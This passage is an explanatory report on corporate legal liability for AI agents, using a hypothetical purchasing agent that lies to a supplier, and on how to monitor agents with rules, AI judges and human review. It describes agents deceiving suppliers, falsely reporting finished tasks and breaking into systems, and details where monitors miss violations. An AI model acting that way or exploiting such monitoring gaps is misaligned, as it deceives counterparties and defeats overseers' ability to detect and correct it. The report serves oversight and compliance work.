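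The memo refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", or SI, a term that President Trump ordered federal agencies on September 29, 2026 to use in official communications as far as the law allows. A footnote gives SI the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals set by people. The term therefore isn't limited to the most advanced models, as its name might suggest. It includes the wholesaler's purchasing agent and probably also the software that forecasts the wholesaler's pan sales.

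### When an agent's conduct becomes the company's crime

"Using SI does not change the elements of an offense," Blanche writes, and unexpected behavior by a system is not by itself a crime. A company also does not escape criminal law by handing a task to an AI system. Prosecutors still have to show that responsible people took part in the crime with the required state of mind, which may be knowledge, intent or, for some offenses, willful blindness.

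This leaves open the gap in criminal liability for fraud. Credit from federal prosecutors helps the wholesaler only if someone there, such as the purchasing manager, knew of the agent's lies or avoided knowing.

A footnote says that the department can also use civil law, and cites the False Claims Act, which punishes false claims for government money. The Act is a good example because it makes a company liable for acting in reckless disregard of whether a claim was true, even without an intent to defraud. Suppose the wholesaler sells pans to army kitchens and its billing agent invoices the army for $40,000 worth of pans that never shipped. If managers had seen the agent make such errors before and left it running unchecked, a court could well find recklessness.

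The False Claims Act also allows lower damages for companies that report their own violations. The government normally recovers three times its loss, plus a penalty for each claim. A company may have to pay only double the loss if it reports the violation within 30 days of learning of it, before any action has begun, and cooperates fully. On the army's $40,000 loss, that would reduce the damages from $120,000 to $80,000. The reduction doesn't depend on the quality of the company's compliance program, so monitoring helps only by finding the false invoices for the company to report.

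Blanche then says that, under most statutes, deficient controls do not by themselves prove intent or any other element of the offense. Otherwise, a prosecutor could argue that a company that failed to monitor its agent must have wanted it to lie. The exceptions are laws that require the controls themselves. Blanche cites the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to maintain a program against money laundering. A bank that willfully fails to do so commits an offense even if prosecutors cannot show that its managers meant to help a particular launderer.

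By the same principle, misconduct does not by itself show that a program was ineffective, and prosecutors may credit a program that gave AI appropriate attention and resources but still failed to prevent the offense. According to Blanche, detection that leads to timely correction and self-reporting "can strongly support" a finding that the program worked. If a wholesaler's controls let the agent's email through at 3 a.m., but the wholesaler discovers the hotel-chain lie at 9 a.m., tells the pan maker and corrects the agent's instructions, it can offer prosecutors some evidence that its program worked.

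These assurances have a mixed effect on a company deciding whether to monitor its AI agents. Weak controls alone will rarely make it guilty of a crime, so neglecting them remains fairly safe. Good monitoring may reveal that a manager tolerated an agent's lies, which could make the company guilty, and Blanche offers only the possibility of credit in return. In the earlier illustrative figures, monitoring saved the company money only if credit removed at least two thirds of the penalty. A company that saw an even chance of a full waiver or no credit would expect an average credit of 50 percent, so it would still save money by not monitoring.

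### Judging what the company delegated

Blanche assesses the program itself using the three questions that the U.S. Department of Justice already asks about every compliance program, which cover its design, its resources and authority, and its results in practice. The part written specifically for agents says that when a company delegates work to an AI system, prosecutors are to examine what the company permitted the system to do, who was responsible for oversight, and whether the controls were a reasonable response to the risks of that work. Technical permissions and instructions to "follow the law" are not enough on their own to make a program effective.

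The wholesaler's case shows why. Even if the company had restricted its agent to the email account and the ordering system, the agent could have deceived the pan maker. Permissions determine which tools an agent can use, and this agent lied using a tool it was supposed to have. An instruction to obey the law is also weak, because the agent has to recognize that a sentence about a future customer is a false statement of fact, and then put honesty ahead of the discount it was told to get. Someone at the wholesaler would have to check whether it does.

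A prosecutor who followed the delegation principle would probably ask the wholesaler why the agent could place a binding order at night, who approved that, and what that person knew about how the agent tended to negotiate. A good answer might be that orders above $20,000 waited until morning, and that a program checked every claim about the wholesaler's customers against its sales records before an email went out.

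Prosecutors are also supposed to consider whether a company's records reliably show what its people and AI systems did. Smalley reports that companies should be ready to explain which tools they use to track and reduce risks, what their AI is authorized to do, and how managers learn of incidents and respond to them. When deciding whether to bring charges, prosecutors will consider how well the company's leaders appear to understand the risks and whether they have put suitable controls in place. A board that has never discussed the purchasing agent would do badly on that point, even if the technical staff had worked carefully.

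In the Department of Justice's (2026) announcement of the memo, Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the task force, recommends that companies limit their agents' authority, monitor effects in real time and welcome independent testing. His advice is more specific than the memo's requirements, which prescribe no particular test. A company that follows his advice would have a good argument to make to a prosecutor, but one that instead reviews its agent's emails the next morning could still argue that this was reasonable for the risk.

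Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward said that the guidance was meant to make the department's assessments predictable. A company can now predict which subjects will come up, but not how much credit a good answer will earn, because the memo attaches no percentage or points to any control. The memo also leaves the choice of tests to the company, so it sets no minimum detection rate or maximum number of false alarms for a monitor. It guides only federal prosecutors, so a state attorney general, a foreign regulator or the pan maker's lawyer can disregard it.

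### The White House Accord

Blanche cites one outside standard as informative, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. Under the accord, as Mascellino (2026) describes it in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models (the most capable ones) should have four layers of controls and audits. The table pairs each layer with something the wholesaler could do on a much smaller scale.

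| Layer | What the Accord asks of frontier companies | A version for the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking other systems | Check the agent's emails and limit the size of its orders |
| Internal review | A team confirms that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems found | An employee outside purchasing plants false claims to see whether the check stops them |
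| External audit | An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls | An outside firm repeats the test and reads a sample of emails |
| Board oversight | An independent committee of directors receives reports from the other three layers and ensures that problems are fixed | A director with no role in purchasing receives both sets of results |

The layers are useful because each one checks the people below it. A team that runs a monitor has reason to think well of it, and an executive with a product to launch has reason to play down a warning. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns, months before its models started breaking into other organizations' computers. A board committee that hears directly from the safety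 staff and the auditors would at least have learned of such warnings, though it could still have ignored them.

The Accord is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the Accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

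The chemical industry's Responsible Care program was a promise without sanctions, and its members did not reduce their toxic releases faster than other companies. The Accord differs in that federal prosecutors may now take it into account. Under the Sentencing Guidelines, a company's failure to follow accepted industry practice counts against its program, and a signatory without an outside auditor would have trouble arguing that such audits are unusual. Breaking a promise can also be expensive in civil court. California's suit against OpenAI already includes the claim that the company's statements about safety were deceptive.

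None of this applies directly to the wholesaler, which has signed nothing and only rents the frontier models that the Accord concerns. A prosecutor who held a company with 300 employees to a standard written for Google would be asking too much. But the wholesaler can easily copy the division of labor in the table, and the second layer takes little more than an afternoon of one employee's time.

### Texas and the NIST framework

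The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, protects companies that follow the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes technical standards. As the statute is worded, the protection covers only violations the company finds by internal review. Some lawyers' summaries say this, but others mistakenly describe a full defense or a presumption that the company took reasonable care.

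NIST released the framework in January 2023. It is voluntary and has four functions. An organization should *govern* its use of AI by assigning responsibility and setting policies, *map* the context and risks of each system, *measure* those risks with tests and other evidence, and *manage* them by deciding what to do and following up. For the wholesaler, mapping might mean noticing that an agent with orders to cut prices has a reason to exaggerate, and measuring might mean counting false claims in simulated negotiations. In July 2024 NIST added the generative AI profile that Texas refers to, which lists 12 risks and more than 200 suggested actions.

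The statute provides that a court may not hold a defendant liable if the defendant discovers the violation through feedback from someone who believes a violation occurred, through testing (including attempts to provoke bad behavior), by following a state agency's guidelines, or through an internal review process. The NIST profile is relevant only to internal review, which a company can rely on only if it substantially complies with the latest version of the profile or with another recognized risk framework for AI. A company that discovers the violation through testing does not need to follow a framework. This provision does not protect a company that follows the framework perfectly but discovers nothing.

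The presumption of reasonable care is a separate provision that applies to every defendant, whether or not the defendant follows a framework. The attorney general can rebut it with evidence. Summaries that connect the presumption to NIST have probably merged two neighboring subsections.

The provision itself requires the company to discover the violation, but not to correct or report it. It also does not specify whether the discovery has to come before the attorney general's first letter. A court might well read such conditions into it, since the legislature can hardly have meant to protect a company that found a violation and let it continue for a year. It is also unclear whether reading an agent's past emails counts as testing or as internal review. If it is internal review, a small company that monitors its agent diligently but has never heard of NIST would lose the defense because of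 how it found the violation.

Most companies will have a simpler way out. Before suing, the attorney general, who alone can enforce the act, must give the company written notice and 60 days to cure the violation. A company that cures it in time avoids the suit if it also submits a written statement with supporting documents and changes its internal policies to prevent a repetition. Otherwise the penalties are as follows:

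- $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that a court considers curable, or for breaking the promises in the company's written statement;
- $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that a court considers incurable;
- $2,000 to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues.

The cure period gives companies a strong reason to correct a violation after the state finds it, but less reason to look for one beforehand. A company that expects 60 days' notice can save the cost of monitoring and wait for the state to notify it. The defense for companies that discover their own violations therefore matters mostly when a violation can't be cured, and a single penalty can then reach $200,000.

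The defense's larger limitation is that the act prohibits very little that an agent is likely to do by accident. A private company may not, for example, develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or in a way that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm or crime. The act does not cover the lie to the pan maker. Suppose the wholesaler uses a second agent to screen applicants for warehouse jobs, and it rejects women twice as often as men. Under the act, an unequal effect is not enough by itself to prove an intent to discriminate, so if nobody intended the result, the company has no violation to discover. The defense is useful mainly for the old problem of the dishonest employee, where one person set up the agent to discriminate and the company found out later.

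Texas law refers to the latest version of the profile, so the profile's content can change without a vote in the Texas legislature. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. A company could build its program around one version and then face different recommendations in the next.

### Colorado's earlier defense

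Colorado's AI Act of 2024 connected frameworks and discoveries more sensibly. It covered systems that make or strongly influence important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and housing, and required deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by those systems. A deployer that carried out the act's listed duties, including a risk management program and regular impact assessments, was presumed to have taken reasonable care.

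The act also contained an affirmative defense with two conditions. The company had to both discover and cure the violation as a result of feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or internal review. It also had to be otherwise in compliance with the NIST framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent. The company had to prove that it met both conditions.

Under this rule, the wholesaler would have had a defense only if it had found the bias in its hiring agent and had a system for managing such risks. Because the duty was one of reasonable care, a company could violate it without intending to discriminate, so the defense could apply to an agent that had learned a bad pattern on its own. The rule was better designed than the Texas provision to credit companies for supervising AI agents.

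Colorado postponed the act's start to June 30, 2026, and has since replaced it, so companies had little chance to use the defense. Published summaries of the new law differ on whether it keeps any such defense, so the safest course for deployers is to plan without one.

### Fines under the EU's AI Act

The European Union treats a company's precautions as one consideration among many. Under Article 99 of the AI Act, national authorities can fine a deployer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for neglecting its duties. The limit for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two, so a wholesaler with 200 employees and €40 million in turnover would face at most €1.2 million. The limits are €35 million and 7 percent for using a prohibited kind of AI system.

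Within those limits, the authority sets the fine after considering all the circumstances. Several of the listed factors resemble parts of a compliance program:

- the company's degree of responsibility, in light of the technical and organizational measures it had taken;
- whether it acted intentionally or negligently;
- how the authority learned of the infringement, and especially whether the company reported it;
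- how far it cooperated to remedy the infringement;
- what it did to reduce the harm to the people affected.

The gravity and duration of the infringement, the size of the company and any profit from the breach also count. The Act does not assign weights to these factors, so an authority might reduce a fine by half or by a tenth for good controls and prompt reporting, and two national authorities could treat the same company differently.

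Still, the list favors companies on a question that divides competition authorities, which is whether to credit compliance measures that failed to prevent an infringement. An authority applying the AI Act is supposed to consider such measures, while the European Commission does not in cartel cases. The Act also covers negligence, so an authority can fine a company whose staff meant no harm, and credit for the company's measures can then reduce that fine.

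Most of these duties concern systems the Act classifies as high-risk, including those used for hiring. A deployer of such a system must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the right competence and authority, monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the provider if it presents a serious risk. The wholesaler's hiring agent would be high-risk, but its purchasing agent would not, because the Act does not list buying pans as a high-risk use.

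The ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques is broader because it covers techniques that have either the aim or the *effect* of distorting someone's decision. A regulator could try to apply it to the lie about the hotel chain, but would have to show that the lie caused or was likely to cause significant harm. The pan maker's loss on one order may well be too small to qualify.

The prohibitions have applied since February 2, 2025, and the rules on fines since August 2, 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Under that timetable, good supervision of a hiring agent will not reduce a fine for breaching these duties before the end of 2027, because the duties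 will not yet apply. Data protection and discrimination law apply in the meantime.

The EU gives credit for following a framework mostly to developers. If a provider's high-risk system meets an official European standard, the law presumes that the system satisfies the requirements the standard covers. When the Commission fines the developer of a general-purpose model, it must take into account any commitments the developer made under an approved code of practice. The list of factors for deployers contains no reference to standards or codes.

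### Credit for following a framework or for results

A legislature that wants to credit companies for supervising their agents could reward them for following a recognized framework, as Ohio does in data security. Since 2018, an Ohio business that suffers a data breach has had a defense to certain negligence claims if it maintained a written security program that reasonably conformed to one of several named standards. A legislature could instead reward results, giving credit to a company that found the violation, stopped it, compensated the victim and reported it. In the memo, Blanche leans toward rewarding results, since he writes most favorably about detection and self-reporting.

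The best argument for frameworks is that a company can control whether it follows one. It knows in advance what to do, can budget for it, and does not lose its credit because an agent failed in a way nobody foresaw. Small companies gain the most, because they have no compliance department to design a program from scratch. Courts also find it easier to compare a company's practice with a published list than to decide what a reasonable company would have done at the time.

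Counting violations can be misleading. Suppose an agent lies in one negotiation out of 500. A company that conducts 200 negotiations a year has about a 67 percent chance of a year without a single lie, even if it checks nothing. A company that conducts 20,000 should expect 40 lies. If its monitor stops 90 percent of them, four still get through, and the larger company looks worse than the small one that checked nothing. A rule that credited low counts would also reward companies for not looking for violations.

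The main objection to frameworks is that companies can follow them only on paper. McKendall and colleagues found that safety violations were no less common at companies with more of the measures that the Sentencing Guidelines recommend. The NIST framework is especially easy to follow on paper because NIST wrote it as guidance for organizations with very different needs. It sets no threshold for compliance, and NIST does not certify anyone. A company could "substantially comply" with 200 suggested actions by writing a paragraph about each. Under Burnat and Davidson's model, vendors would probably soon supply those paragraphs with the agents they sell.

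Frameworks also become outdated quickly. NIST finished its generative AI profile in July 2024, when most companies used language models to produce text for a person to read. Its advice on false output is still useful to the wholesaler, but it offers much less guidance on an agent that sends the false statement itself and places an order based on it. A court that gave credit for following the profile in 2026 would be rewarding precautions designed for a somewhat different kind of system.

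Results are harder to fake when they consist of what the company did about a violation. The pan maker can confirm that the wholesaler called on Tuesday, admitted the lie and repaid the $40,000. Evidence from environmental law supports this, since plants that disclosed their own violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve. But a careful company that looked for violations and found none, perhaps because there were none, has nothing to disclose. Under a pure results rule, it would earn no credit if a violation later came to light some other way.

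Colorado's abandoned defense was all-or-nothing, which made it harsher than necessary, but it suggests a compromise. A legislature could offer a 60 percent credit, with 10 percentage points for following a suitable framework and up to 50 for finding, correcting and reporting the violation. On a $500,000 fine, a wholesaler that had excellent compliance documents but discovered nothing would pay $450,000. One that also caught its agent's lie and repaid the supplier would pay $200,000. A company that looked in good faith and found nothing could earn part of the 50 points by using tests run before the offense to show that its monitoring would usually have caught that kind of lie.

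## What monitoring would have to show

A wholesaler proves little by telling a prosecutor that it monitors its AI agent and has found no lies. To judge whether the monitoring would have caught a lie, the prosecutor needs three figures: the share of the agent's actions that the monitor checks (coverage), the share of real violations it flags (the detection rate), and the share of harmless actions it flags by mistake (the false alarm rate).

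A company can easily get a perfect score on any one of these measures. A monitor that flags every email has a detection rate of 100 percent, and one that flags nothing has no false alarms. A program that scans every email for swear words has full coverage but would miss the lie about the hotel chain.

### What a deployer can watch

The agent works through the wholesaler's systems, so the wholesaler can see most of what it does. Each use of a tool, known as a tool call, leaves a record of the request, with details such as a recipient or a quantity. The wholesaler can also read the agent's messages, track its payments and check which permissions it uses.

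On the night of the hotel-chain lie, the tool calls and the payment would have looked normal. The lie was only in the text of the email, and a reader would have needed the wholesaler's customer list to recognize it.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends tracking overall figures too, such as error rates, the volume of messages between agents and the share of tasks that need human help. The company can tell from a sudden jump that something has changed. But a few lies a month in thousands of negotiations would hardly affect these figures.

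### Rules, AI judges and human reviewers

A fixed rule compares an action with a condition that someone wrote in advance, such as a $20,000 limit on orders. It takes little computation, checks every action and always gives the same result for the same action. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a simulated flight-booking agent with 20 policies and wrote fixed rules for 16 of them, including a passenger limit and a ban on certain destinations. The other four depended more on the meaning of a conversation, such as whether the customer had clearly agreed to a booking.

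Rules can also block an action before it happens. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents, and a fixed gate refused requests in 5 of 90 steps. The gate stopped one agent all seven times it tried a forbidden delete command. A rule that checks emails against the wholesaler's sales records would catch an invented hotel chain if the email named it, but probably not if the email mentioned only "a major new client in hospitality".

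Some monitors instead learn what normal behavior looks like and raise an alarm when the agent departs from it. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) tested one on programs that played video games or managed server capacity. The monitor missed 3 percent of 295 failures in one game, 12 percent of 34 in another and none of the 46 server failures. But such a monitor responds to any change, harmful or not. If the wholesaler's agent has invented customers since its first night, the monitor would treat those lies as normal behavior.

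A second AI model, often called an AI judge, can read a message and decide whether it breaks a policy, even if nobody foresaw the exact wording. Mishra and colleagues used one for the four policies that depended on meaning, then had two members of their team label the same cases. The judge caught 38 of 42 violations but also flagged 121 of 165 harmless cases. It gave the same answer more than 90 percent of the time when asked again, so consistent answers don't show that a judge is accurate.

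The information a judge receives also affects what it can catch. *ScopeJudge* (2026) explains that more context should make a judge more accurate, but also costs more and exposes the judge to more text that could mislead it. Anthropic's judge for its coding agent, Claude Code, reads only the user's requests and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that this judge cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. A judge that reads the wholesaler's emails without the customer list would have the same problem with the hotel chain.

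Human reviewers can understand context and call a supplier to check a fact, but they are slow and lose concentration. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers reviewed a coding agent's commands as they worked. Each tester saw one clearly dangerous command, and only 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

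Someone who reviews a sample afterward, with no other task, should do better. But even careful reviewers miss problems. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two of them reviewed the same 80 conversations with an ordering agent. One found problems in 15 conversations and the other in 9. In seven of the eight conversations they disagreed about, one of them had missed a real defect.

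The wholesaler would do best to combine these methods. Rules can check every order and payment, an AI judge with access to the sales records can read every message, and a person can review a random sample of all actions, including those that raised no alert.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the wholesaler's agent conducts 10,000 negotiations a month and takes 20 actions in each, for a total of 200,000 actions. Twenty of those actions are violations. The monitor checks every action. It flags 80 percent of the violations and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the other actions.

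| | Violations | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | About 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 4 | About 198,980 |
| Total | 20 | 199,980 |

The monitor classifies more than 99 percent of actions correctly, but fewer than 2 percent of its alerts identify real violations. Harmless actions outnumber violations by about 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. The monitor is still useful, because a reviewer who checks its alerts finds about one violation in every 64, compared with about one in every 10,000 actions checked at random.

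Companies can usually reduce false alarms only by missing more violations. Anthropic's judge works in two stages, a quick filter followed by a more careful check of what it flags. In Anthropic's test, the filter alone missed 6.6 percent of real violations and flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions. The two stages together missed 17 percent and flagged 0.4 percent. At these rates, the wholesaler would catch about 19 of the 20 violations with the filter alone and get 17,000 false alarms a month. With both stages, it would catch about 17 and get 800 false alarms.

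A false alarm rate means little unless the company also says what it is a percentage of. For agents that take 200,000 actions a month across about 10,000 negotiations, a rate of 0.5 percent means 1,000 false alarms a month if it applies to actions but only about 50 if it applies to negotiations.

A monitor with high coverage can also miss many violations. Suppose it checks all emails and orders but not the messages the agent types into suppliers' websites. Those messages might be only 5 percent of the agent's actions but contain half of its lies. The monitor would then cover 95 percent of actions but catch only 8 of the 20 violations.

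The number of alerts is also a poor guide to the number of violations. Statisticians can estimate the share of actions that are violations with this formula:

(alert rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The wholesaler's 1,016 alerts are 0.508 percent of its actions, so the formula gives about 20 violations. But if the actual false alarm rate were 0.4 percent, the same number of alerts would imply about 270. Few companies know their false alarm rate that precisely. Zhang and colleagues add that the formula is useless if a monitor flags nothing.

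Reviewing the alerts, counting the real ones and dividing by the detection rate gives a better estimate of the total. If the monitor detects 80 percent of lies, 16 confirmed lies suggest a total of 20. If the detection rate is unknown, 16 is only a minimum. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its counts of AI models cheating on tests as lower bounds, even though it checked its monitor against cases that people had identified.

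### How a company could prove its figures

The company can measure the detection rate by planting violations and counting how many the monitor flags. The wholesaler might insert 100 false claims into copies of real negotiations, so that no supplier receives them. If the monitor catches 80, the true rate for claims of that kind is probably between 71 and 87 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). If it catches 320 of 400, the range narrows to between 76 and 84 percent. A prosecutor could base credit on the lower end, which would give companies a reason to run more tests.

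The planted claims have to resemble the lies the agent would tell. A hundred versions of the hotel-chain email would show only that the monitor recognizes that email. A better set, written by someone who did not build the monitor, would include invented rival offers, exaggerated volumes and false deadlines.

Repeated runs of the same scenario add less evidence than the same number of runs of different scenarios. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, all 720 attempts to hijack a Claude model failed when the safeguard was on. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would probably be below 0.4 percent. But the test ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If runs of the same scenario usually have the same result, the test shows only that the rate is probably below about 4 percent.

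To show that violations are rare, the company has to review actions chosen at random, whether or not the monitor flagged them. If one action in 10,000 were a violation, a random sample of 30,000 would contain none only about 5 percent of the time. A company that reviews 30,000 and finds them all clean can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is lower than that. The calculation is

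(1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 0.05

The wholesaler's agent commits violations at exactly this rate, so the wholesaler would expect to find three in such a sample and would probably fail the test. A clean sample of only 300 actions would prove much less, because the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, or 2,000 violations a month.

The same reasoning applies to false alarms. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) calculates that a monitor with no false alarms in 10,000 harmless samples could still have a true rate of up to 3.84 in 10,000. For the wholesaler, that would be as many as 77 false alarms a month.

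A clean sample is weaker evidence if reviewers miss violations. If they recognize only 80 percent of the lies they read, the wholesaler needs a clean sample of about 37,500 actions instead of 30,000. Reviewers also need to see whole negotiations, because a single action is hard to judge out of context. A random sample of 1,500 complete negotiations contains 30,000 actions and, if clean, would show that fewer than about one negotiation in 500 includes a violation.

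An AI judge could do most of this reading if the company keeps checking its judgments against those of human reviewers. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes such a system for online content. An AI model labels a sample, and the company compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three human reviewers before relying on them. People continue to check a random part of each day's sample after that.

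Planted tests measure how well the monitor works, and random review cannot replace them. The wholesaler's monitor misses four violations a month, and a random sample of 30,000 unflagged actions would contain none of them about half the time. A sample with no violations would therefore be weak evidence that the monitor catches everything. Random review can still reveal kinds of violation that nobody thought to plant.

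### What published tests have found

Little public evidence exists on how well these monitors work. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood", and most published results come from coding or customer service.

Anthropic's figures come closest to those in the wholesaler's example. It tested for false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' coding agents, and for missed violations on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had approved. The judge caught about 43 of the 52, which suggests a true detection rate between 70 and 91 percent. But the 52 were all actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so the test excluded violations that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.

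In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The wholesaler's monitor could make a similar mistake by treating "get the best price" as permission to bluff.

A stress test of the same judge produced much worse results. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the testers placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The system blocked 27 of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority. The reported rates imply that 51 of the 142 never reached the judge, because Claude Code lets some actions through without consulting it. The judge blocked 30 percent of the 91 that did reach it. Poor coverage and poor detection both contributed, and the company would need to fix them in different ways.

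Zhang and colleagues studied an ordering agent for a coffee brand in Singapore, using randomly generated test conversations. An AI judge scored the conversations, but the automatic gate that decided whether each one passed did not use those scores. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged nothing, while human review found 23 defects. In a larger set of 220, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but none of the notes caused a conversation to fail. The company could still have truthfully told a regulator that an AI model reviewed every conversation.

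The judge handled errors within a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, better than errors that depended on earlier messages, such as a wrong item in the cart. The wholesaler's agent could mislead a supplier across several messages, by making a vague claim on Monday and treating it as fact on Thursday.

Agents also sometimes report that they have finished a task when they haven't, which matters to a manager who reads only a morning summary. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared ways to detect these false reports. When each method flagged 10 percent of the agents' runs, the best AI judge caught 13 percent of the false reports and a simple statistical detector caught 72 percent, though half of the detector's alerts were false alarms.

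| Source | Test | Problems caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 52 real violations and 10,000 real tool calls | 83% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 94% | Not measured |
| Anthropic | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 89% | Not reported |
| besthub.dev | 253 actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 19% | 20% |
| Mishra and colleagues | 207 judgments on a simulated booking agent | 90% | 73% |
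| Zhang and colleagues | 100 conversations with 23 defects | 0% | 0% |
| *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* | False reports of success, simple detector | 72% | About 5% |

The results vary so much partly because the tests differ. A clearly dangerous command is easier to recognize than an action that is forbidden only because the user never approved it. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) examined this problem by giving AI guards the same operation with different authorizations. One guard gave no usable answer in 67 of 160 cases. The study counted those cases in the guard's results, and a deployer should do the same when its monitor crashes or times out.

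None of these tests measured how well a monitor catches lies to suppliers. A prosecutor can therefore learn little about the wholesaler's purchasing agent from a vendor's claim that its monitor catches 89 percent of dangerous commands. The wholesaler would have to test the monitor on its own agent's negotiations.

### When the model changes

A test result applies to one version of the agent and one version of the monitor. If the vendor replaces the model behind the purchasing agent in March, the 80 percent detection rate from January may no longer hold. The new model might word its false claims differently, or write longer emails that raise more false alarms. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, an AISI study (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that newer models are becoming harder to monitor. An old detection rate is therefore more likely to overstate than understate how well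 a monitor works on a new model.

Improving a monitor also changes its miss rate. The safety company Apollo Research tested Anthropic's judge with synthetic attacks. Anthropic then strengthened the judge, and its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught.

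The wholesaler should rerun its planted tests after every significant change to the model, the instructions, the tools or the monitor. Using the same 100 tests makes a decline easier to detect. Suppose the monitor now misses 12 claims it used to catch and catches 2 it used to miss, so its score falls from 80 to 70. If the change had made no real difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 77 times. The same scores from two different sets of 100 tests would be weaker evidence of a decline. The wholesaler should also add new tests, because it may have tuned its monitor to the old ones.

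The wholesaler may not know that the vendor has changed the model, and outside tests are an unreliable way to find out. *CertClaim* (2026) compared methods for checking whether a service runs the model it claims to run. One method wrongly flagged 73 percent of honest services in one setting, and a different method flagged all 36 honest services in another. A contract that requires notice before each update, or lets the customer keep a fixed version for a time, would be more dependable.

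The wholesaler also can't inspect the model's internal computations, and the vendor may not show it the reasoning text the model writes before acting. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) summarizes discussions among 30 experts. They pointed out that another company may hold the records a supervisor needs. The supervisor may see only the final output, even if the error happened in an earlier step or in a task the agent passed to another service. Jenkins and colleagues leave open who should watch for changes in an agent's behavior after launch, and what evidence should justify approving it again.

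Despite these limits, the wholesaler could have caught the hotel-chain lie without knowing anything about the model's reasoning, because the false claim was in its own outgoing mail. It would be unfair to deny the wholesaler credit for being unable to see inside the model. But a prosecutor could reasonably ask why it did not check that mail, and whether, before signing the contract, it tried to get the vendor to agree to give notice of updates. If the vendor refused, the wholesaler could still run its planted tests every month, so that an unannounced update would not leave its figures out of date for long.

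## What logs would have to show

An investigator examining the hotel-chain lie a year later will depend on the records the wholesaler kept. In the December 2026 memo, Attorney General Todd Blanche tells prosecutors to assess whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its people instructed, decided and did, what warnings there were, and what the AI system did. Robinson illustrates the test with an agent that reprices a supplier contract, emails the other side and books the order overnight, which is almost exactly the wholesaler's situation.

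The records have to cover people as well as software because a fraud charge normally requires a guilty person. A complete set of the agent's emails would not show whether the purchasing manager asked for the lie, noticed it and kept quiet, or never noticed it.

### The questions in the memo

One of the memo's sample questions is whether independent personnel can rebuild an agent's actions across systems and third parties. Independence matters because the employee who set up the agent may be under suspicion, and could fill gaps in the records from memory. The wholesaler's records of a single purchase might be spread over the agent software, the model provider, the mail server, the ordering system and the supplier's website. An outsider can put them in order only if the systems' clocks agree and a common reference number links the entries.

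The wholesaler could test this by having someone from the accounts department pick 60 past orders at random and try to rebuild each one without asking the purchasing team. If all 60 attempts succeed, the wholesaler can say with 95 percent confidence that it could rebuild at least 95 percent of its orders.

Prosecutors are also supposed to ask whether a company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. Many systems delete old records automatically. If the wholesaler's system deletes them after 30 days, the pan maker complains on day 25, and the IT department takes a week to stop the deletion, the records of that night will be gone. The company needs a way to suspend deletion within hours, including at its vendors. Deliberately destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is itself a crime.

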